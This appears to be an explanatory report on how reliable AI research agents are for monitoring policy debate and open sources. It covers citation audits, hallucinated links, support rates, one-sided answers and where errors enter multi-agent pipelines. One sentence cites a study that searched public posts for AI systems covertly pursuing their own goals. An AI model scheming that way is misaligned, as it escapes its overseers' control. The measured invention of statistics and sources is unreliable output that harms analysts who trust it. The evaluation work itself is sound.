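# Reliability of AI research agents for monitoring policy debate and open-source intelligence

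## How research agents monitor policy debate and open sources

An AI research agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can use a search engine and a web browser. Given a question, it plans searches, opens pages and writes an answer or report with links to its sources. OpenAI released its version in February 2025 under the name "deep research", which people now use for this whole type of product. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promises a cited report after 5 to 30 minutes of unattended work and lists policy among the intended fields. Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer similar tools.

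Analysts of AI safety and governance have two main monitoring jobs for a research agent. One is to follow policy discourse, meaning what governments, parties, companies, campaigners and media say in public about a policy. For example, an analyst might want a brief every Monday on who said what about an AI bill. *Understanding AI-Powered Deep Research Tools*, a primer for legislative staff, includes a similar sample prompt for a comparison of pending healthcare bills across all states, including stakeholders' positions.

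The other job is early warning of AI incidents, which is a form of open-source intelligence (OSINT). In *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines OSINT for the US intelligence agencies it oversees as intelligence that comes only from publicly or commercially available information and addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. A collection of news clippings is therefore not OSINT until it answers a specific question. People outside government can also do this work. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public posts for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own. They argue that databases built on news reports serve early warning badly because an entry can take days, weeks or months to appear, and because journalists prefer incidents with a human story or a death to technical ones.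 An emergency response may need the information within hours.

In the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by APPAM, a US association for policy research, 84% of 322 respondents had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and 80% named accuracy as a barrier to wider use. APPAM recruited respondents through its own newsletter, email and social media, so AI enthusiasts may be over-represented. A general assistant is also not always a research agent. Analysts at UK think tanks mostly limit their use of AI to menial tasks and publicity, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026).

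### What the agent does, step by step

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's work to three actions. "Search" returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, "fetch" returns the text of one page, and "stop" ends retrieval. Between actions, the model reads the results and chooses what to do next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising in most current products. Some systems divide this work among several agents. In Anthropic's Claude Research agent, a lead agent plans the work, several sub-agents search in parallel, and another agent handles the citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

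An agent preparing a Monday brief first decides whether to search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models differ a great deal in this decision. A model that doesn't search answers from its training data, which cannot contain last week's speeches. A model that does search turns the analyst's request into a few short queries, then adds names, dates and places as results come in. These queries may be too vague, nearly identical to one another, or slanted. For example, a search for "criticism of the AI bill" returns critics' views, and a brief based on those results will make the bill look as if it has no supporters.

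The search engine then returns a list of results from its sampling frame, the set of documents that the search could have returned, as opposed to everything published. Amani and colleagues report that the engines behind these products return few results per query and that each engine favours different websites. The finished brief does not show what was omitted at this stage. For example, if the engine has not indexed a regional newspaper, the brief will leave out its coverage without an error message.

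A few monitoring projects publish their frame. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the sources. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". Only events with an AI-related tag reach the monitor. An incident that appears in a court ruling or on a user forum but gets no press coverage is therefore outside the frame, and later steps cannot recover it. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. Analysts who use commercial agents rarely have even this much information about the frame.

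Next, the agent should open the pages. Yu and colleagues use the term "surface-level skimming" for working from the snippets without opening the pages. Some pages cannot be read because the site blocks automated visitors, the link is dead, or the content is a video that the agent cannot process, which is a problem when a committee hearing exists only as a recording.

The agent extracts passages from the pages it can open. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which "reader" agents extract snippets of evidence and tag each one with an identifier computed from the page's address, so that the system can trace it back later. The tag doesn't preserve the snippet's context. If a reader agent extracts "we oppose the bill" from a paragraph that began "Unions told the committee", a later step that works from the snippet alone can't identify the speaker.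 The agent can also fail to use a relevant passage that it has already retrieved, an error that Yu and colleagues call observation neglect.

The agent then combines the material it has collected. When sources conflict, it may rely on whichever it found first without reconciling them. It may also stop collecting too early. If the outline calls for a paragraph on, say, the opposition party's position but the evidence is missing, the agent may fill the gap from memory, which Yu and colleagues call "synthesis hallucination". Over a long run, it may also drift from the question, so that a brief about the bill becomes one about AI in general.

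Research agents often add citations in a separate step, late in the process. A citation is unsupported when the linked page does not back the claim it is attached to, which can happen when one link at the end of a paragraph is meant to cover four sentences. Amani and colleagues also found claims that rested on pages the agent had retrieved but never cited, and others with no visible source. These claims may be true, but an analyst who clicks the nearest link will not find them there.

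Last, the agent may sort the items into categories, such as supporting the bill, opposing it or neutral. Researchers call this coding, and the written rules for it a codebook. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives two reasons to use a language model for this: there could soon be too many reports for the people available, and a model can re-sort old reports when the categories change. In the OECD's monitor, a small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one decides whether the rest are "incidents" (AI led to actual harm) or "hazards" (it plausibly could have). The models then also classify each article, and the event gets the most common label among them. Entries such as the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* show readers a summary and a reason for the label, both marked "AI generated". Sorting can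 produce duplicates as well as wrong labels. The monitor gathers articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event.

### A fact, a report and a count

How much these errors matter depends on what the analyst asked for. Some questions have only one answer, such as the date of a committee vote. Yu and colleagues call this kind of task deep search. The agent only has to get the answer right, and the analyst can usually check it in a minute on the parliament's website.

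A cited report is harder to get right and to check. Yu and colleagues ask that it support its claims with evidence, deal consistently with sources that disagree, and cover the task. A brief whose sentences are all accurate and properly cited can still be bad if the agent missed the week's most important speech.

A count over time, such as the number of hostile articles per month, can show the right trend despite many mistakes, provided the mistakes stay the same from month to month. Suppose newspapers run 50 hostile articles in March and 50 in April. An agent that finds 40 each month misses a fifth of them but still gets the trend right. If a software update raises April's count to 45, the chart shows hostility up by an eighth when nothing has changed. The OECD faces this problem in its own data because it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. It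 has been re-labelling the earlier incidents with the new method to keep the series consistent. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage rises, falls or comes and goes. Those are trends in media coverage, and a theme can gain share because editors have taken an interest in it.

### Six questions for a cited claim

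In this invented example, a Monday brief on an AI bill contains the linked sentence "The ministry opposes the bill", referring to a small country's digital ministry. Each item below gives a different version of what the analyst finds when checking the sentence, which fails at a later point in each version.

1. Does the page exist? The link leads to an error message, and no web archive holds a copy. The address begins with the ministry's real domain and ends in a plausible date, but the model probably made it up (a hallucinated URL).
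2. Is the page on the topic? The link opens a genuine press release from the ministry, about broadband subsidies.
3. Does it support the claim? The press release is about the bill. In it the ministry asks for a six-month delay to one clause and welcomes the rest.
4. Is the statement given to the right speaker? The page is a newspaper interview in which a man urges parliament to reject the bill. He used to be the minister and now works for a trade association.
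5. Is the source credible? A website with no named staff reports that the ministry opposes the bill, on the word of an anonymous official. The ministry has published nothing of the kind and no other outlet has the story.
6. Is it representative of the debate? The ministry's spokeswoman did oppose the bill, on the record. But the prime minister's office, the economics ministry and most of the governing party back it, in speeches that the agent never found. The sentence is true, and a reader of the brief will come away believing that the government is against the bill.

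Software can do part of this list. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) presents three automatic checks that correspond to existence, topic and support. The link check requires no judgement, because a program simply requests the page and records whether it gets readable content. A paywall or a block on automated visitors also counts as a failure, so a failed link does not prove that the page never existed. For topic and support, a second language model compares the claim with the text of the page. A claim fails the support check if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the matter uncertain. The second model could still wrongly pass the claim in the former minister example, because the interview does contain opposition to the bill, though not from the ministry.

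Judging a source's credibility requires knowledge from outside the page, and intelligence agencies have long had rules for doing so. ODNI's 2015 directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to cite the most original source they can use and describe what bears on its quality, including its age, possible bias and the chance of deliberate deception. For sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages, agencies must keep a record for at least a year. Federal News Network reported that a further standard, signed in December 2024, covers how to cite AI-generated material.

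The same directive strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base, covering its strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most, and where they corroborate or contradict one another. This summary comes closest to addressing whether the sources are representative, which checking links can't establish. To judge that, the analyst has to know the sampling frame and, preferably, to have looked for what the agent did not find.

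### Consistent and wrong

When a brief sorts several hundred statements into "supports" and "opposes", checking single claims is not enough, and the analyst also needs two concepts from measurement theory, reliability and validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct. Content analysis, the systematic study of texts, requires both. Its aim, according to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, is "replicable and valid inferences from texts" (quoted in Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*).

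A coder who filed every statement containing the word "concerns" under "opposes" would label the same statements the same way a month later, but some of the labels would be wrong. A consumer group that has "concerns that the bill is too weak" wants more regulation, and a minister who says "this bill answers the public's concerns" is in favour. The coder would mislabel both statements every time. A second coder with the same habit would agree with the first on every item, which is why Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement between coders as evidence that the labels are right.

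Coders could judge what each speaker means instead of relying on a keyword. Nakamura and colleagues point out that this kind of judgment gets closer to the concept being measured but is harder to repeat than a mechanical rule, which tends to miss the concept. A better codebook makes the judgments easier to repeat. It would have to settle, for example, whether a group that wants a tougher bill counts as opposing the current one. Even then, two careful readers will interpret some statements differently.

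## Automated audits of citations

An automated audit collects the citations from a large number of AI answers and uses a program to check each one. Researchers can test tens of thousands of citations this way, far more than people could open and read. The three main audits cover different items on the checklist above. One tests whether cited pages exist, another tests whether they support the claims, and a third includes a test of whether answers to debate questions give both sides. The audits tested models released between 2024 and early 2026.

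### Does the page exist?

The largest audit, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), covers more than 220,000 links. A program requests each address much as a browser would and labels the link "non-resolving" if the server returns an error or doesn't respond. It then looks for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A non-resolving link is labelled "stale" if there is an archived copy, because the page must once have existed, and "hallucinated" if there is none. The program makes an exception for the error code 403 ("forbidden"), which many academic publishers send to automated visitors even when the page is fine.

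Depending on the model, 5–18% of links were non-resolving and 3–13% were hallucinated. These ranges are based on a fairly small part of the data, a total of 23,269 links from ten models' answers to 100 questions, mostly about finance, science and technology. Most of the other links (168,021) come from three models' answers to expert questions in 32 fields, for which the paper gives only non-resolving rates: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program took these links from the records of each model's web searches, so these rates mainly show how often search tools return dead pages. Non-resolving rates ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and the rate was 6.0% in journalism, probably the closest field to policy monitoring.

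The paper also compares deep research agents with "search-augmented" models, which answer after a single round of searching. The pooled hallucination rate was 10.7% for the two agents tested and 4.8% for the search models. But the agents differed greatly, with a rate of 13.3% for Google's Gemini agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. The pooled rate for agents is close to Gemini's because Gemini supplied almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent did better than all four OpenAI search models in the test (5.4–8.8%), while Google's did much worse than Google's search models (4.6–4.8%). The results therefore show that one product had a serious problem in 2025, but they are weak evidence about deep research agents in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect it to check.

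The number of invented links in a report also depends on how many links the agent gives. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report had around 15 that the test counted as invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, and the same test counted one or two of them as invented.

### Gaps in the archive

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because the program leaves out unclear cases, some of which are dead links. They opened 600 links with unclear responses in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. This suggests that the audit missed some dead links, but it doesn't settle how many of the dead links were invented, because judging that depends on the archive.

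The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages. If a ministry takes down a press release that the archive never saved, the test will count the link as hallucinated. The paper concedes this in a footnote but also defends the lower bound there. The main test also raises false alarms by treating a failed connection as a dead link. In the browser check, about half of the links that had failed to connect belonged to working sites.

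Other errors make the rate too low. Some sites return a normal-looking page for any address, so an invented link there passes as live. Sites that block automated visitors may send the same refusal for real and invented addresses. More than half of the 600 links led to some kind of block. The browser check counted these links as "not dead" because the site was running, but that doesn't prove the page exists. Because there are errors in both directions, the rates are better read as estimates than as lower bounds.

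A similar test by Amani and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the archive problem. It classified 2.0% of 159,580 links that ChatGPT had cited from its own search results as hallucinated. Search engines normally return only pages they have found, so most of these were probably real pages that had disappeared without an archived copy. The rate was lower, at 1.0%, for links that ChatGPT had supplied without a search result. If gaps in the archive can produce a rate of about 2%, they could account for much of the 3% that Rao and colleagues found for two Claude models, but not for Gemini's 13%.

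False alarms are likely to be more common for small countries and regional newspapers, because the archive covers some languages and domains much better than others. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found the same problem in law when it tested whether AI models could spot invented court citations using CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. About 10% of the real citations in the test came from commercial databases and were not in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the citations missing from CourtListener as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. The stronger models usually searched for the case elsewhere. An analyst who finds a dead link should do the same, for example by searching for the title of the press release, before concluding that the agent made it up.

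### Repairing dead links

Rao and colleagues also released a free tool, urlhealth, which tests individual links in roughly the same way. An agent can call the tool while it writes and replace the links that fail. On a sample of 435 questions, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks. It also helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case over 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live.

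urlhealth tests only whether a page loads. In the invented example of the ministry and the AI bill, an agent could replace the dead link with the ministry's press release on broadband subsidies, and the new link would pass. The experiment did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A repaired brief may therefore be harder to check than the original, because a reader who finds a dead link at least knows that something is wrong.

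### Does the page support the claim?

Onweller and colleagues applied their three checks (working link, relevant page, factual support) to reports by 14 models. The questions came from two public benchmarks for research agents. These are the results for nine of the models, ordered by support:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
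| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A working link is very weak evidence that a source supports the claim it is cited for. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, yet fewer than half of its citations passed the support check. Newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and also below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

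The results for the last two models in the table are less certain because these models often failed to produce a cited report. OSS-120B produced one for 40% of questions and Llama 4 Maverick for 30%. The paper gives a total of 130 questions, but all the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth (such as 83.3% and 96.7%), which suggests that each model was tested on 30. In that case, Llama's scores come from nine reports.

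Suppose the Monday brief has 40 citations. At 77% support, the best score in the table, about 9 of them would fail the check. At 48%, GPT-5.4's score, about 21 would fail. In either case, almost all 40 links would open, and most would lead to a page on the right subject. If 9 citations are bad, an analyst who checks five at random has about a one in four chance of finding nothing wrong.

### How strict is the support check?

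The paper calls its third measure "factual accuracy", but a claim can be true even if its citation fails, because omissions and unclear cases also count as failures. For example, a citation fails if the brief gives the correct date of a committee vote but links to a list of the committee's members. Such failures may be common. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the product and setting, were supported by a page that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. In these cases the analyst has to find the source again but hasn't been misinformed.

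The scores also depend on how the program pairs sentences with links. It applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Writers sometimes intend this, but if the link was meant only for the last sentence, the others will probably fail.

Long documents could cause further failures. The relevance check uses only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. The paper doesn't state this limit for the support check. If the same limit applied there, a claim about clause 40 of a bill would fail even when the link led to the full text. Bills, committee transcripts and consultation responses are much longer than 800 words, so an analyst running this kind of check on policy sources should make sure the judge gets the whole document.

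The judge is a language model. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. Several of them later tested judges more thoroughly in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models a long report in which about 60% of the cited claims contained deliberate errors. Human reviewers had checked the entire answer key. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even for the subtlest kinds of error, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

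A judge like that would make the support scores too low. Suppose it wrongly rejects a fifth of good citations and never accepts a bad one. A measured score of 77% would then correspond to true support of about 96%, and a measured 48% to about 60%. In the brief with 40 citations, the number of unsupported ones would fall from 9 to 1 or 2 for the better model, and from 21 to 16 for GPT-5.4. This correction is only an illustration, because Leung and colleagues used a single report that they had designed to be difficult, and real judges also accept some bad citations, which makes scores too high. Still, it shows that the best models' scores depend heavily on the judge, while GPT-5.4's would remain low even after the correction.

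### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do before writing. They limited the number of tool calls, meaning actions such as running a search or opening a page, and measured the share of citations that passed the support check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
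| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant (both above 92%) at every limit. The paper reports an average fall in support of "approximately 42%". This figure is in percentage points, as it averages a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. Relative to their starting levels, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude. GPT-5.4's support fell unevenly, by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 more up to 100 calls, and another 20 at the last step.

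The paper attributes the errors to information overload, meaning that the model mixes up which fact came from which page when it has more pages to combine. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate overload from other changes that come with more research. A report based on two calls probably makes fewer and simpler claims than one based on 150, and simple claims are easier to support. If longer reports also have longer passages before each link, the program will attach more sentences to each citation. The experiment covers two models, and the paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the results. Tracing the errors to a particular step inside the agent requires a different kind of experiment.

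The experiment suggests that a long search does not guarantee accurate citations, so a brief that draws on a hundred pages needs at least as much checking as a short one. It does not show that analysts should limit an agent to two calls, because it did not measure what the reports left out. A brief based on two searches might have good citations and still miss most of the week's debate.

### One side of the debate

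A policy brief can have perfect citations and still give only one side's arguments. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) is an audit that measures such one-sidedness along with seven other qualities. It put 303 questions to public AI search products through their websites, and the results date from August 27, 2025. Of these questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against contested policies. The audit used versions that lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

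An LLM judge sorted the statements in each answer into those that agreed with the slant of the question, those that disagreed and those that were neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers 54.7% of the time. The figure was 63.1% for the deep research modes of both Perplexity and You.com, 80.1% for Gemini's and 94.8% for Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode. Rates for ordinary AI search ranged from 49% to 90%. The exception was ARI, another You.com product, which listed about 199 sources per answer and gave no one-sided answers, but its sources did not support 63% of its relevant statements.

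These rates don't measure how often a neutral request leads to a one-sided brief. In the paper's example, GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban on bottled water when asked for reasons to ban it, and against a ban when asked for reasons not to. Both answers did what the question asked. The example is still a useful warning for policy work, because analysts can write slanted questions without noticing. An analyst might ask, "Why are unions worried about the AI bill?" and get a brief that leaves out the unions that support it. Analysts can guard against this by also asking the opposite question and comparing the answers.

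The measure is also lenient because a single sentence for the other side makes a 50-sentence answer count as balanced. It doesn't measure whether the space given to each side matches the real debate, so an answer that gives equal room to the governing party and a lone campaigner passes. The paper reports how well the judge agreed with people on two of its tasks, but not on sorting statements into for and against.

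*DeepTRACE* also tests support, but more leniently than Onweller and colleagues do. The judge compares each statement with every source the answer lists, so a claim can pass even if the link beside it is wrong. Even so, 12.5% of relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode had no support in any listed source, as did 53.6% from Gemini's and 97.5% from Perplexity's. The judge's decisions on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 examples).

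Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. It is unclear how 58% of Perplexity's citations could be accurate, as the same table reports, if almost none of its relevant statements had support. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The large gap between GPT-5 and the others is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Newer models

Later audits suggest that invented links have become rare when a model cites from search results. Amani and colleagues tested three models released between February and May 2026 on the same set of user questions. Among links that came from search results, their archive test flagged 0.1% for Grok-4.3, 0.2% for GPT-5.3 and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are low enough that gaps in the archive could explain most of them. The program could not check another 7–12% of the links. A model's settings may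 also matter. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references were easier to verify when the model spent more effort on reasoning.

Newer results on whether citations support the claims they are cited for are harder to compare because each study uses its own test. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost every citation was to a real paper, but 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support the claim. The rate was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6, two models that almost never invented a reference. Most models in the audit by Onweller and colleagues had much higher failure rates, and one likely reason is that *OpenBioRQ* had a separate category for partial support. Its judge read only the title and abstract of each paper, so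 it could have missed support further down. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) used scientific questions and an automated score from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to citations. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 0.42 and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking scored 0.53.

The most encouraging results come from having models cite word-for-word quotes, which a program can look up in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quote that passed this check for 98% of its claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, and the older GPT-4.1 Mini for only 34%. A genuine quote can still fail to support the claim, or come from a different speaker than the brief says. But the analyst can find the quote on the page and read the sentences around it in seconds, whereas checking an ordinary link to a committee transcript could take half an hour.

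None of these studies repeats the three checks by Onweller and colleagues on research agents built from newer models, so the 24–77% range from those checks covers only models up to early 2026. An analyst using a later model would learn more from checking 20 or 30 citations in that model's briefs than from the table.

### What the agent left out

All the programs described here start with a finished answer, so they can test only the citations it contains. A brief that correctly quotes the ministry's opposition to the AI bill but misses every speech in favour would pass the checks for existence, relevance and support. The *DeepTRACE* measure would detect the omission only if the brief contained no statement in favour of the bill. The audits also don't check whether a source is credible, so an anonymous website that repeats a rumour about the ministry can pass as easily as the ministry's own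 press release.

An agent can raise its share of supported citations by dropping every claim that is hard to source, but this makes the brief worse. Onweller and colleagues found that the companies whose models cited the most tended to have lower support, and suggest that selective citation may be a better strategy than exhaustive citation. That may be true for accuracy, but an analyst who needs to know everyone who spoke about a bill can't judge a selective brief by its support score alone.

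An audit of links could catch references that an agent invented, but not ones it missed. Measuring omissions requires an independent list of what the agent should have found. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) took this list from a published review of experiments on heart muscle and asked deep research agents to find the original studies behind the review. The agents' results varied widely, with some references missing and others invented. The paper also cites Clark and colleagues (2025), who found that searches with language models missed 68–96% of the relevant studies.

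A scientific review's reference list can be used to check what an agent missed, but nobody publishes a complete list of last week's statements about an AI bill. To find out what the Monday brief misses, an analyst has to compile such a list by hand for at least a sample week, from parliamentary records, press releases and newspapers, and compare it with what the agent found.

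## Experiments that trace where errors enter a report

An audit of a finished report can show that a citation doesn't support its sentence, but not why. The search engine may have returned a useless page, a summary may have distorted a good one, or the model that wrote the final text may have attached the wrong link. To tell which happened, researchers need a log of the input and output of each part of the system. They can get these logs from open-source research agents but not from most commercial products.

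### From web page to brief

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. In May 2026 these were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a public set of 100 research tasks.

All three divide the work in roughly the same way. A "searcher" shortens the pages the search engine returns by copying out passages (snippets) or writing a summary. A "researcher" turns this material into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the final report. MS-Agent also has a "reporter", which drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them. Three models may have reworded a union's press release before it reaches the Monday brief, and the last may never have received the whole page. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone.

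The method tests each component against its own inputs. An LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) takes one sentence the component wrote and searches everything the component had received for word-for-word passages that support it. It then checks whether those passages had citations and whether the sentence kept them. The test assumes that the inputs are correct, so an orchestrator that accurately repeats a false note passes.

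A sentence can fail in four ways. The table shows what would lead to each label if the orchestrator wrote, "The teachers' union backs the AI bill but wants it to ban emotion recognition in schools."

| Error | What the notes contain | What the orchestrator cites |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The union's support for the bill, but nothing about emotion recognition | The union's press release |
| Reliance on uncited input | Both points, but no source for the ban | The press release |
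| Uncited output | Both points, with a link to the press release | Nothing |
| Insufficient citations | The support, from the press release, and the ban, from a committee transcript | Only the press release |

The judge checks for the errors in this order and stops at the first one it finds, so each sentence gets one label. "Hallucination" here means that the component's inputs don't fully support the sentence, which may still be true. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator added points about a Japanese consumer study that were missing from its notes, though some of them did appear in the study. The other three errors leave the analyst with a missing or incomplete source for something that was in the notes.

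To test the automatic method, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two students reading each sentence and a third settling disagreements. After correction for chance, the first two readers' agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The automatic method matched the final human label for 76% of sentences (0.62 after the same correction), but with only 50 sentences, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. The test is therefore too imprecise to support conclusions from small differences between components, though many of the differences that Hirsch and colleagues found are large.

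### Where three open systems fail

The main test used 20 English questions from DeepResearch Bench. Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to 10 sentences per component for each question, which gave 110 to 200 samples for each component in the table below. These are the shares with a mistake:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
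| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Models are mostly reliable when they summarise one page at a time, as the searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit do. AI-Q's searcher summaries cover all the pages returned for a query, and 62% of the sampled sentences failed. Combining pages may cause these errors, but the comparison isn't controlled. AI-Q gets its summaries from Tavily, a commercial search service that returns a ready-made answer along with its results, so the 62% could reflect the quality of Tavily's answers as well as the difficulty of summarising several pages together.

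Hirsch and colleagues then worked backwards from the final reports. They first measured citation recall, which is the share of sentences needing a source that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they traced the supporting passages back through the log until they reached a component that had made an error.

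In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. About 31% of all errors were hallucinations, as were 30% of the orchestrator's 200 errors. The rest were citation mistakes.

The orchestrator's 84.7% share of errors seems to conflict with the table, where AI-Q's researcher fails more than twice as often as its orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the trace works backward from the report and stops at the first faulty component. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error counts only against the orchestrator. The shares therefore show where the last mistake happened, and improving the researcher's notes might prevent more errors than its 14.8% share suggests.

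The other two systems failed differently. MS-Agent's errors arose about equally at the orchestrator and the reporter, and its reports sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a web page. A reader can't follow such a citation, even if the note had a good source. All of TrajectoryKit's errors arose at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. Typically, it invented a very precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent for overall report quality, so an analyst can infer little about a brief's sourcing from how polished it is.

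TrajectoryKit runs every component on one small model, while AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think the choice of models explains the difference better than how the systems divide the work. Confirming this would require running one system with different models in the same role, which they did not do.

The type of task also affects where errors enter. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted failed searches by the earliest mistake from which the agent couldn't recover. On BrowseComp, which asks about facts that are hard to find, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of search direction. The share was about 6% on GAIA, which has more general multi-step questions, and more failures there came when the agent combined its evidence. If an agent fails to find an obscure remark by a minister, it therefore probably went wrong early in the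 search. For a brief on a well-covered bill, the writing stage may be the greater risk.

### Giving the writer more of the source

Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs on AI-Q, using all 50 English questions in the benchmark. The first replaced the researcher's notes with the copied snippets they were based on, because snippets had the lowest error rate in that system. This raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions not to use information without a citation, and raised recall to 69.6%. Citation precision, a measure of whether the cited sources are relevant to the sentence, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the first repair and to 91.0% with the second. Report quality barely changed.

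These improvements require few resources, but even the repaired system did not fully support about 30% of the sentences that needed a source. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so part of the five-point gain could be due to chance.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test of how much source text the writing model needs. A small model on a laptop wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. When it received 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%, with most of the gain coming between 400 and 800 characters. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, support fell when agents made more tool calls, so reading more of each page may help even where collecting more pages does not. Longer excerpts did not reduce omissions in Chaganti's test, where the briefs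 cited only about 40% of the relevant papers at either length, mainly because the search had not found the others.

### Errors during a long search

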